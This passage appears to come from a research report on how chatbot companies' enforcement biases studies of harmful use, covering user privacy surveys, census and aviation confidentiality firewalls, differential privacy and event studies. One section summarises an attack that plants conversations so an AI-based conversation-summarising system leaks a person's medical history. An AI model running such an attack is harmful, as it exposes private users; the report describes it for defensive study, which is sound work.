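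Classifiers that judge meaning should prevent much of the error that word lists caused on Reddit and Instagram, but not the error from false or missing context. Chatbot users will probably use odd spellings less often than the evidence from social media suggests, and that evidence is little help in predicting how often they will lie about their purpose.

Some of the social effects shouldn't carry over to chatbots at all. When Facebook deleted a comment in a short thread, other people in the thread also broke the rules less often, probably because they had one fewer angry comment to answer. A private conversation with a chatbot has no other participants to affect. For the same reason, people who leave a chatbot are less likely to be made more hostile by a group that moved with them.

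Leaving a chatbot should be easier than leaving a social platform, because a fraudster who switches chatbots has no audience to lose. Members of r/The_Donald who moved off Reddit lost much of their audience, and more than half of the people who posted disappeared from the community.

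## What is known about chatbot users

Evidence from chatbot users is more limited than evidence from arrestees, crime victims or Reddit members. Most of it comes from questionnaires and interviews, which record what people say they do. Only one of the studies below observed people typing, and it had ten participants. None compared users' behaviour before and after a company tightened enforcement. The studies are more useful for learning whom people have in mind when they withhold something, which is often neither the company nor the police.

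### Do users think their chats are private?

In a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users by Tran, Lu and colleagues, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Nearly half had nevertheless discussed health topics with ChatGPT, and over a third had discussed their finances. According to *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), an earlier version of the same study, participants on average disagreed that their chats would stay private.

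So doubts about privacy don't silence people altogether. But someone who asks about headaches without mentioning how much they drink could truthfully say in a survey that they had discussed their health, and the answer wouldn't show that they left out the important part.

People also know little about what companies do with their conversations. Of the 906 regular British chatbot users surveyed for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, 36% knew that their conversations could be used to train models, and 14% knew that they could opt out. The survey ran in June and July 2024, so awareness may have grown since.

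People may also know that a company keeps their conversations without expecting it to act on them. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines the published policies under which large American AI companies report users to the authorities. It leaves future surveys to test whether people who know about these policies become less likely to seek help. So as of October 2026, researchers on this subject were still proposing the study most relevant to harm research.

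### What ordinary users hold back

In the British survey, 37% of people who used chatbots in their free time said they never entered sensitive information, and another 26% said they never edited it out. These answers may be unreliable, because people don't always notice when they disclose something. The researchers give the example of a user who asks for help with depression and doesn't think of the question as sensitive.

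Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, avoided this problem by watching people work. They asked ten computer science students to summarise documents, sort emails and do similar tasks with an imitation of ChatGPT. The documents contained names, addresses and American social security numbers, and the students didn't know the study was about privacy. Eight showed no sign of thinking about privacy. A ninth left out some details at first but then stopped doing so, and the tenth hardly used the chatbot. None used the privacy settings.

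In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain kinds of personal information. Eight of the nine students who saw it used it to remove or disguise at least some of the information. Four also began deleting details by hand before the panel could flag them. The students presumably already knew that a social security number is private, but most acted on that knowledge only when reminded.

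If enforcement works the same way, a warning or a closed chat should change what people type far more than a clause in a usage policy. The experiment is only suggestive, because the personal details were invented, every student saw the panel in the second session, and the panel warned about information leaks, not punishment.

Many of these precautions would also make no difference to a harm study. If a man removes his name and address from a message about killing himself, a classifier can still detect the danger. He affects the measured rate only if he leaves out the suicidal thoughts or keeps the whole conversation out of the data. Surveys that ask whether people remove personal information therefore overstate how much people conceal in ways that would change the measured rate.

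### When friends can read the chats

There is better evidence that people avoid whole subjects when they expect someone they know to read the conversation. For *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), Song, Lee and colleagues surveyed 245 people in South Korea who shared a chatbot account and interviewed 36 who did. They recruited participants through personal contacts, social media and university forums, so the sample doesn't represent Korean users in general.

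People who share an account can usually open each other's conversations, and 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted doing so. Knowing this, some wrote more politely or avoided personal subjects. One considered asking the chatbot to tell their fortune from a birth date but decided not to. Others deleted conversations, used temporary chats or opened a separate free account for private questions.

Enforcement might provoke the same responses, but the threat is different. A sister or colleague who shares the account can laugh at a question about fortune-telling, but only the company can report someone for breaking OpenAI's rules. The company is also easier to forget about, because its staff's conversations don't appear in the user's sidebar. Some interviewees even preferred sharing an account with strangers to sharing with friends, because it felt more anonymous. By that logic, people may feel less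 embarrassed about a reviewer they don't know than about a brother.

Opening a separate account hides a conversation from friends, but the chatbot's provider still has it, and a study that samples conversations could still include it.

### People who fear prosecution

The closest evidence on fear of the authorities concerns abortion, which some American states have banned since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health, half of whom lived in states with a ban.

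In those states, six participants avoided asking chatbots about abortion, mainly because of the legal risk, while two had asked or said they would. In the other states, four would not ask and five had asked or would. This gap is weak evidence by itself. With so few people, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in five if the law made no difference.

Eight of the 18 participants explained that they thought the government or the police might receive their data. One said people in states with a ban should assume their searches go "straight to the authorities". Participants often drew these fears from stories about other technology, such as period-tracking apps and police requests for search histories. One said no such case involving a chatbot company had come up yet. People can therefore start to censor themselves before a chatbot company has reported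 anyone.

Participants were also cautious about lawful subjects. One wanted to ask Microsoft's Copilot about miscarriage but didn't. Another asked about period cramps using a separate account, a private browser window and software that hides a computer's location. They said they wanted privacy in general, so fear of prosecution may not have been the cause.

Fifteen of the 18 participants felt comfortable or neutral about discussing reproductive health with a chatbot in general, but for many of them abortion was an exception. A study that measured only the number of health conversations could therefore seem sound while missing most of the questions about one subject. Those questions can be urgent. One participant, in a state where abortion was legal, had asked Google's Gemini how much bleeding should worry her during an abortion at home. A woman too frightened to ask would go without the answer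 and would also be missing from a study of users at risk.

Kaleva and colleagues recruited only people who already used chatbots for such questions, so they could not have interviewed anyone who was too afraid to do so at all. But the participants mostly worried that the state would demand records for a prosecution, a far more serious threat than a ban.

### People in distress

People who turn to a chatbot for comfort often become less careful about privacy. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Americans who had felt that a chatbot responded to them with empathy. Almost all said they told the chatbot more as a result, including details of grief and trauma. Most (12 to 15 people, by the paper's definition) took no steps to protect their privacy in these exchanges.

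Most users knew they were talking to a program. Some found disclosure easier because a program couldn't think less of them. This fits survey evidence that people admit more to a machine than to a human interviewer.

The study came out in October 2026, but Cao and colleagues recruited participants between June and August 2025, before most of the news about police referrals, so it provides less evidence about enforcement than its date suggests. They also chose people who had found chatbots empathetic, and such people are probably more trusting than average. This recruitment would probably have missed anyone who had stopped confiding in ChatGPT after reading about an arrest.

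In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked a larger sample, 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a month, how privacy controls would affect people's willingness to use a chatbot. In their written answers, participants worried about partners, relatives and friends who might pick up their phone, and about courts. One feared that being too honest about mental health could lead the police to come to their home. Another said they would refuse to use a chatbot that required a second proof of identity, because it would make conversations easier to trace.

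Some people clearly have such fears, but the study doesn't establish how many, because participants raised them unprompted. About one in six participants doubted that any privacy control offered real protection. People who are resigned in this way can seem indifferent to privacy and still withhold information. One of these participants said they typed only what they would be happy for everyone on the planet to know.

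Many people confide in chatbots about serious problems. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide with ChatGPT, a figure that Kwesi and colleagues cite. But many others may still be keeping quiet. If a tenth of the people who would otherwise have mentioned suicide didn't, a count of one million would leave out about 110,000 people.

### Banned users and organised offenders

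These surveys are of little use for measuring deliberate wrongdoing. If 1% of regular users relied on chatbots for fraud, the British survey's 906 participants would have included only about nine such people, and they would have had no reason to admit it.

Individual cases show more clearly what happens after a ban. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, over discussions of gun violence. On 10 February 2026, the same person killed eight people and then died by suicide. According to Vennavally-Rao (2026), *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, a reporter for the magazine Mother Jones found from the conversations that the shooter had used a second account after the ban, which also contained discussions of weapons and fantasies of mass killing.

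The ban therefore did not deter this person or drive them to another company. A researcher who excluded banned accounts would lose the conversations from the first account but might keep those from the second, and count their author as having no history of violations. OpenAI had not said by late September whether its systems ever flagged the second account. It says it has since improved its detection of people who return after a ban, and that it would now report the first account to the police.

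A single case can't show how often this happens, and this one became public only because it ended in murder. Most people banned for violent conversations presumably never attack anyone, and nobody has reason to investigate whether they opened another account.

Organised offenders should find a ban even less of an obstacle. The spammers and resellers whom Anthropic removed in 2024 ran many accounts at once, so losing one would have done little to stop them. Companies learn about such groups only when an investigation succeeds, so the published cases omit the groups that hide best. The argument that organised offenders will hide their activity or leave the platform therefore rests mainly on their motive for doing so.

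### Growth despite the publicity

One objection to this worry is that people still share sensitive information with chatbots. Some WildChat users entered sensitive details even though they had agreed to let researchers collect their conversations. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a collection that included confidential contracts and people's questions about their relationships. Use has also kept growing. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025.

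This is good evidence against a mass retreat from chatbots, but much weaker evidence against a change in particular conversations. People who disliked being recorded could avoid WildChat. Users had chosen to share the conversations that Google indexed, but they may not have realised that strangers could find them through a search engine. Neither collection shows what the same people would have typed under a threat of punishment.

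Growth in total users can also hide departures. If 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users had quit over privacy, 40 million people would have left, but ten times as many new users would have joined. The newcomers might ask about different things, so even a steady share of sensitive conversations could hide the loss of people who used to have them. The growth figures show that enforcement has not caused a mass departure, but a much smaller loss could still distort a harm study. In the worked example of fraud, 98% of harmless users stayed and the measured rate still fell by almost half.

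### News stories as natural experiments

A better test would compare what people typed before and after they learned something new about monitoring, as researchers did with Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden disclosures. Several news stories since 2025 might allow such a comparison, though each has problems.

*OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in July 2025 that a court could require the company to hand over users' most sensitive conversations. OpenAI also said that year that it might refer some users to the police. Only the second announcement concerned enforcement, but any users who became more cautious in late 2025 might have been reacting to either one, or to the discovery that shared chats were appearing on Google.

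The Tumbler Ridge shooting attracted far more attention, but its likely effect on users is unclear. The public first learned that OpenAI had banned the shooter and had not called the police. Some readers may have concluded that the company rarely reports anyone. Others may have expected it to become stricter, as it later did. If these reactions cancelled each other out, usage would look unchanged even though the story had affected many people. The shooting would also have prompted innocent questions about guns and mass murder, much as the war in Gaza led people to read Wikipedia's article on Hamas.

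In September 2026, news broke that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's answers. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, notes that the contractors don't see usernames but can sometimes see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user. The story is a useful comparison because it is about users being read, not punished. If sensitive conversations fell as much after this story as after news of police referrals, embarrassment or a general dislike of being watched would be a likelier cause than fear of the law.

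The Mother Jones article on the Tumbler Ridge conversations came out ten days after Constantin's report. OpenAI published its referral figures on 30 October. An analyst comparing August with November would measure the combined effect of all these stories and students' return to school. A court case also kept the Tumbler Ridge conversations in the news (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

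Separating these effects would require daily data, which companies hold, and probably a comparison between people who saw a story and people who didn't. OpenAI's public Signals figures are only monthly, and they may no longer include people who reacted to the news by deleting conversations or opting out of training.

### Routes out of the data

Deletion is the most common of these exits, at least among people who use chatbots for emotional support. Kwesi and colleagues showed each participant four of nine privacy controls and asked whether they had used them. For each control, the table gives the share of people shown it who had used it in emotional conversations.

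| Control | Had used it |
|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 46% |
| Delete the account and all its data | 25% |
| Opt out of model training | 14% |
| Process conversations only on one's own device | 4% |

These are shares of people, but the bias in a harm study depends on the share of conversations that disappear. If people deleted 20% of their conversations about a mental health crisis and 5% of all others, and crisis conversations made up 1% of the total before deletion, a perfect classifier would give a rate about 16% too low.

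Much of this deletion has nothing to do with enforcement. Temporary chats, which don't stay in the user's history, appealed to participants about as much as deletion did. Fifty people said they didn't want to come across their own low moods later, and one called the saved conversations a "cringe archive". A researcher who found many deletions after enforcement tightened would therefore need to know how many there were before.

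The number of people who opt out of training could change faster. In the experiment by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, none of the ten students looked for the opt-out setting on their own, but four opted out when the panel showed it to them. A fifth meant to opt out but decided against it after reading the company's explanation. A redesigned menu or a popular news story might therefore remove many people from a study within days, without any of them becoming more or less likely to cause harm.

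Many people use more than one chatbot. Of the 21 people whom Cao and colleagues interviewed, 19 had used at least two chatbots. In the larger survey by Kwesi and colleagues, 29% used more than one for emotional support. A person can therefore take an awkward question to another company and keep using the first for everything else. The first company would still count that person as an active user and would see no sign that the question had gone elsewhere.

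Few people in distress seem likely to run a model on their own computer. Only 4% of the participants shown the on-device control had used it, and 33 people were unsure what it meant. Some who understood it worried that the chatbot would be less capable. People with technical knowledge are probably more likely to run a local model. In the interviews by Kaleva and colleagues, the only two people who considered all reproductive health questions too sensitive for a chatbot both had technical backgrounds, and only they described elaborate precautions or avoiding chatbots entirely. An organised group of fraudsters can recruit someone with those skills, so running a local model is probably an option mainly for the people a study of misuse most needs to count.

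## Keeping research apart from enforcement

If people hold back because they fear punishment, a company could promise that nobody will use its research against them. A firewall is a legal, organisational or technical barrier that backs such a promise. Census officials, health researchers and air-safety experts built firewalls long before chatbots existed, and some worked better than others.

### The American census

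Title 13 of the United States Code lets the Census Bureau use people's answers only for statistics. No other agency may see an individual's answers, and an employee who reveals them can go to prison for up to five years. In 1982 the Supreme Court refused to let local governments see the bureau's address lists, even though they were challenging its count in court.

In 1961 the Supreme Court allowed the Federal Trade Commission to demand a company's own file copies of its census forms, because the law protected only the copies that the Census Bureau held. Congress extended the protection to companies' file copies the following year.

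In early 1942 the U.S. Census Bureau told the army how many Japanese Americans lived in small areas, down to city blocks in some places. The counts contained no names, but they helped the army plan the removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast. That March, Congress suspended the confidentiality of individual census answers for the rest of the war. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson found in 2007 that, after the suspension, the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

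None of this could have distorted the 1940 census, because people had already answered it, but it could have distorted later censuses once people knew what had happened. The episode also shows that removing names protects individuals better than it protects groups, and that a legislature can lift a legal barrier when the public is most afraid.

### Certificates of Confidentiality

In 1970 Congress allowed the government to protect drug researchers from having to identify the people they studied. It later extended the protection to other health research. Since 2017, studies funded by the National Institutes of Health have received a Certificate of Confidentiality automatically. The certificate bars researchers from handing over identifiable information in legal proceedings unless the participant consents.

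In 1973, New York's highest court upheld an early version of this protection in a murder case. A witness to the killing had told police that she had seen the killer in the waiting room of a methadone clinic, and prosecutors demanded photographs of the clinic's patients. The director, Robert Newman, refused, and a judge held him in contempt. The high court sided with Newman, even though the photographs might have identified the killer.

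Certificates do not override laws that require people to report child abuse or certain infectious diseases. They may also do little to make people more candid, since promises of confidentiality produced only small gains in the survey experiments described earlier.

Researchers without federal funding can apply for a certificate too, so an AI company studying conversations about suicide might qualify. The certificate would cover its research files but probably not the same conversations in its ordinary logs, which resemble the file copies that the Federal Trade Commission obtained in 1961.

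### Why American pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a Trans World Airlines jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*.

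The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots for breaking its rules, responded in 1975 with a programme for reporting such incidents. It offered a limited waiver of penalties, but pilots didn't trust it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) traces part of the distrust to an earlier FAA study of near-collisions, whose contributors believed that the agency had manipulated their data or left it out.

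The FAA then asked NASA to collect the reports, because NASA had no power to punish anyone. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. Since the FAA's own programme had also offered to waive penalties, the move to NASA probably explains much of the improvement. But most aviation organisations had opposed the FAA's programme and agreed to recommend NASA's to their members, which may have mattered as much.

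NASA staff first check each report for crimes and accidents. An analyst may call the reporter for details. The analyst then detaches the strip with the reporter's name, mails it back as a receipt, and removes the names of people and companies from the text. NASA keeps no copy of the strip.

Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, distinguishes two protections. Under *use immunity*, the FAA can't use a report against the person who wrote it. Under *transactional immunity*, the FAA doesn't punish that person for the incident even if it learns of the incident from someone else. Reynard, who directed the reporting system, thought it could have started without transactional immunity but not without use immunity.

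Transactional immunity was also the harder of the two to defend. At first, one person's report protected everyone involved in the incident. Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish this protection in 1979 because the agency believed it interfered with enforcement. After protests from aviation groups, the FAA settled for a narrower version. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency can still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension if the person broke the rule inadvertently, reported it within 10 days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The case also must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

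NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name attached, and tells the reporter it has done so. Reynard explains that NASA's staff can't put themselves above the law by withholding such information.

The FAA states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management. The people filing reports seem to have been candid, since Reynard found human errors, often the filer's own, in more than 70% of about 297,000 reports. But NASA concedes that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of incidents. The waiver gives pilots most reason to report mistakes that the FAA might discover anyway, so the system may miss mistakes that nobody else noticed.

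The exceptions make aviation a poor model for studying fraud, because they limit pilots' protection to honest mistakes and fraud is deliberate and criminal. The model fits users at risk better, because someone with suicidal thoughts has committed no offence and may speak more freely after a credible promise of protection.

### Denmark's rise in reports

In 1997 a freedom of information request forced Denmark's aviation authority to release the contents of incident reports. There were half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to Christensen's *Learning from Incidents* (2007). In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers over a near-collision at Amsterdam's airport in 1998. The court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Incident reports still fell by half, according to Moxon in FlightGlobal.

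Denmark changed its law on reporting flight safety incidents in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that people who report an incident within 72 hours are immune from punishment unless it involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. It is an offence to reveal a reporter's identity or to fail to report an incident.

In the first year, reports from air traffic controllers rose from 15 to 980, according to GAIN Working Group E, an aviation safety group. Most of that 65-fold increase can't have come from controllers reporting the same kinds of events more openly, because the earlier 15 reports all seem to have concerned aircraft that came closer together than the rules allow, while the new law also required reports of equipment failures and minor departures from procedure. Reports of aircraft coming too close rose about threefold, to between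 40 and 50.

Confidentiality may not explain all of the threefold rise, because the law that made reporting safe also made it compulsory. Some controllers may have reported because they feared a fine for staying silent.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives a smaller increase, just over 75%, for reports on flight operations. Part of this may have been a recovery from the fall in 1998. If these reports had also halved by then and stayed at that level until the law changed, a 75% increase would have brought them back to only 88% of their 1996 level.

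The 1998 drop is therefore better evidence about fear, because no new duty to report complicates it. It suggests that exposure can quickly deter about half of the people who would otherwise report. But accident investigators also stopped giving the authority supplementary information at about that time, which may have contributed to the drop.

### What an AI company could separate

An AI company could put barriers between research and enforcement at several points.

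| What it separates | What the company would do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Copy sampled conversations into a research store without account details | Users may have named themselves in the text |
| Staff | Give enforcement staff no access to the research store | The same executives may direct both teams |
| Purpose | Promise in its terms never to use research against a user | The company can change its terms |
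| Timing | Wait several months before telling enforcement staff about patterns | Serious misuse may continue in the meantime |
| Legal access | Destroy the link between research copies and accounts | Police can still demand the original logs |

All five barriers protect the research copy of a conversation, but enforcement software still reads the original. Census answers and pilots' reports exist only because someone asked for them, so the people who collect them can control who sees them. Users talk to a chatbot because they want help, and the company can search those conversations for violations whether or not anyone studies them.

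A firewall between research and enforcement does little for a user who fears being referred to the police, even if it works perfectly. It can keep research from adding to the user's risk, but enforcement continues, so the user still has a reason to hide things. To remove that reason, the company would have to restrict enforcement itself, at least for some users or subjects.

Separating staff may also ease the pressure that Campbell's law describes. Researchers who don't report to the managers responsible for the misuse rate would find it easier to publish a bad result.

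### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic's 2026 pilot partly achieved this kind of independence, though none of the three groups involved set out to measure misuse. A Stanford group studied how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford group studied how people feel while using it, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time it saves programmers.

Each group wrote its own questions and tried them on the public WildChat collection. After a legal and privacy review, Anthropic ran the questions on Claude conversations, and its staff read every resulting category before sharing the results. The agreements limited the company's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic, and Anthropic says the corrections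 it requested concerned how the groups described its tool.

These limits protect researchers from a company that simply dislikes their results, but they leave room for judgement, and Anthropic's Societal Impacts team had the final say on what to share. A company that wanted to hide misuse could withhold an embarrassing category by claiming that it would help people evade enforcement. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did so, and it has published the same results that the researchers received.

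Anthropic also paid for an outside privacy audit. It gave specialists at Imperial College London the results it planned to publish, $1,000 of Claude credit, and two weeks to identify a user or learn something private about one. They could do neither. They did link one category to a popular open-source software project, but not to any person or small group using it.

In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a category. That would make people harder to identify, but it would also hide more of the rare behaviour.

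The audit covered only outsiders working from published results, and Anthropic states that its description of the threats doesn't cover its internal use of the tool. The audit is therefore good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify a user from those results, but it didn't test whether enforcement staff could use a research finding to find an account. For a user who fears a ban, that untested question matters most, because the Safeguards team receives aggregated findings.

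### What differential privacy would add

Anthropic's protections rely largely on AI models to leave out private details. Differential privacy instead sets a mathematical limit on how much the results can depend on any one contribution. Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set with one conversation removed. A method M is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S:

probability that M(D) is in S ≤ e^ε × probability that M(D′) is in S

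The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing a conversation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.105, so someone reading the results can learn very little about whether that conversation was in the data. To protect a person who has many conversations, a system must treat all of them as a single contribution. Many practical systems allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.

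The usual way to do this is to add random noise. For a simple count, the average size of the noise is 1 ÷ ε, or 10 when ε is 0.1. That would barely affect a count of 2,500 conversations about fraud, but more than a third of the time, a count of 20 would be off by 10 or more.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google, applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. *SHIP* (2026), a paper on a newer method, describes Urania as a differentially private version of Clio. In Urania, an AI model picks out keywords from each conversation, and a differentially private algorithm groups similar conversations. The system then adds noise to the keyword counts in each group and summarizes the group using only the most frequent keywords. A name that appears in only one conversation is very unlikely to reach the summary, even if the AI model fails to remove it.

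Google used Urania to study requests for images in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), which reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to non-private ones. Privacy protection therefore need not make results less useful for common subjects. It is a bigger problem for rare harms, because the noise that hides one person's name can also hide a new kind of fraud that only a few people have tried.

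In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested what can happen without a formal privacy guarantee. They ran their own copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations mixed with WildChat data, and planted other conversations designed to make the system reveal one person's illness. Knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases. When the attack appeared to succeed, their answers were almost always right. The AI model that checks the summaries for private details missed serious leaks.

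Anthropic had considered whether attackers could skew a study by planting conversations, and judged it impractical. It publishes a study's dates only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act, and the planted conversations would have to be selected in a random sample from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. They also argue that malicious actors already send AI companies very large numbers of conversations.

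Random sampling is a strong defence against an attack on a particular person. If a study used one conversation in a thousand, the target's conversation would be missing 99.9% of the time, however many others the attacker planted. The attack remains good evidence that several imperfect safeguards don't add up to a guarantee, and that a company shouldn't promise one. (Kairouz also helped create Urania, the main alternative.)

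Ordinary safeguards can still prevent simpler leaks. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted made-up contact details and other recognisable phrases in 3,000 artificial conversations. When summaries quoted users, the planted text leaked in 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. A minimum group size of 25 and a filter for such text stopped every leak, which is unsurprising because the filter was designed to recognise the planted text. These safeguards also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

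Differential privacy would make it safer for researchers to share results with enforcement staff, since the results would reveal almost nothing about any one user. But it wouldn't hide a large group. Adding noise to the 1942 counts would not have stopped the army from seeing which neighbourhoods had many Japanese American residents.

### The case against separation

Suppose research software processes a conversation in which a man describes when and how he will attack a school. Under a strict firewall between research and enforcement, nobody would warn the school. If he carried out the attack, the company would have to tell the victims' families that it had his plan and had forbidden its staff to act on it, and more accurate statistics would be a poor excuse. OpenAI faced anger over its handling of the Tumbler Ridge account, and a company that had decided in advance not to act would be even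 harder to defend.

The law may also prevent a company from keeping research apart from enforcement. American online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. In 1976 California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. It is less clear whether a chatbot company has a similar duty, but courts and legislatures could impose one. A company might try to avoid the duty by ensuring that no employee sees an individual conversation during research, but to a victim's family it would look as if the company had chosen not to know.

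This objection is much stronger against restricting enforcement than against protecting research data. A company that scans its ordinary logs for threats could detect the man's plan whether or not his conversation was also in a study, and most conversations never enter one. A research firewall would still have a downside, because bulk analysis can reveal abuse that single conversations don't, such as the 2024 spam network.

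Courts can also override a company's promises. In May 2025 a judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI later failed to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations secret. A company that has destroyed the link between a research copy and an account can't hand that link over, but a court may order it to stop destroying such links.

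Finally, users may not notice the barrier or believe in it. Few chatbot users read privacy policies, and most of the arrestees who had used cocaine denied it despite a promise of confidentiality. New Zealand's aviation authority had trouble convincing even professionals. It promised to punish only reckless behaviour, but carelessness was still an offence. GAIN Working Group E reports that the authority didn't expect pilots to trust its discretion fully until the law changed.

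### Partial barriers

A company could accept the duty to act and still limit when its research leads to action. It might publish a short list of exceptions, such as a credible threat to someone's life and child sexual abuse material, and promise that research would never lead to action on anything else. Denmark's air traffic service works this way. According to SKYbrary, its investigators reveal the author of a report to managers only in cases of lost competence, gross negligence or substance abuse.

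The list of exceptions would have to be specific. An exception for "serious harm" could cover almost anything, and users wouldn't know what it included, just as they don't know now what gets referred to the police. Even with a clear list, people would have reason to hide the listed subjects, so researchers should publish results on those subjects separately and treat them as less reliable.

The company could also let researchers share less with enforcement staff than enforcement staff share with them. Researchers benefit from seeing the enforcement classifiers' judgements, but enforcement staff don't need to know which conversations the researchers studied. The company could let researchers pass on only aggregated findings about patterns of abuse, as Anthropic does. It could also publish a record of each time they did so, so that outsiders could check how often this happens and what happens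 afterwards.

An outside body could apply the exceptions. The FAA pays for the aviation reporting system, but NASA runs it and guarantees its confidentiality. A university or public agency could do the same for conversation research, and a committee of users' representatives could oversee it, as pilots' and controllers' groups oversee the aviation system. Moving the conversations to another organisation would give hackers and courts a second place to look for them, so it might be safer for that body to control the research software on the company's own servers.

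All these arrangements leave enforcement in the ordinary logs unchanged. To reduce users' fear of enforcement, a company could offer volunteers use immunity, promising not to ban or report them for anything they typed during a study, apart from listed exceptions. People with suicidal thoughts might then say more than they do now. Fraudsters might join for the protection, so the company would probably have to exclude deliberate misuse, as the FAA does. Fraud would then remain as hard to measure as before.

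## Detecting and correcting the bias

Even with a good firewall, enforcement uses the ordinary logs, so researchers also need to estimate how much it distorts their figures. They can track how users respond to new information about enforcement, or compare the logs with evidence from other sources.

### Event studies

An event study compares behaviour just before and just after a known date. A simple one might compare the share of ChatGPT conversations about weapons before and after 30 October 2026, when, according to Rijo, OpenAI disclosed its police referrals. The result would be hard to interpret. Constantin reports that OpenAI also tightened ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks, so people may ask fewer questions about weapons simply because the chatbot refuses to answer.

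Comparing topics and groups of users would help. In this invented example, the figures are changes in the number of conversations.

| | Sensitive topics | Neutral topics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who saw the news | −12% | −4% | −8 points |
| Users who didn't | −3% | −2% | −1 point |

Comparing with neutral topics accounts for anything that reduced use in general, such as a holiday. Comparing with users who missed the news accounts for anything that affected sensitive topics for everyone, such as the new refusals. The remaining drop of 7 points is the estimated effect of the news.

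The estimate depends on how comparable the two groups are. People who read about police referrals may be unusually interested in crime, and may tell friends who missed the story. A comparison between places with different amounts of local coverage would be more convincing. For example, the arrest of the farmer in Espírito Santo presumably got more attention in Brazil than in Portugal, so researchers could compare Portuguese-language conversations in the two countries.

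Comparing services could help detect whether users are leaving one of them. On 5 October, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) described how a Florida woman was charged with a felony after telling Claude about her violent ideas. If conversations about violence then fell on Claude and rose on ChatGPT, some users had probably switched. But the gap between the services would exaggerate the effect, because it would widen by 200 if 100 conversations moved from Claude to ChatGPT. If the story made people wary of every chatbot, both services would lose conversations and the comparison would show little.

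All these comparisons assume that the groups would have changed in the same way without the news. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) shows how easily that assumption can fail. It compares Reddit communities before and after ChatGPT's launch, and finds that those offering information and those offering personal support were already diverging before the launch, at rates close to the effects it was studying. Researchers should therefore check whether the groups moved together over many earlier weeks, and test whether a false event date also produces an "effect".

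Anthropic's tool can already support a basic event study. For METR's research, Anthropic sampled conversations from before and after a Claude release. But each study draws its own random sample and the tool doesn't follow people over time, so a drop in sensitive conversations could come from the same users holding back or from different users in the sample. Anthropic also recommends fixed categories for measuring prevalence, because two runs on the same data sort conversations into different clusters.

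### Randomised notices

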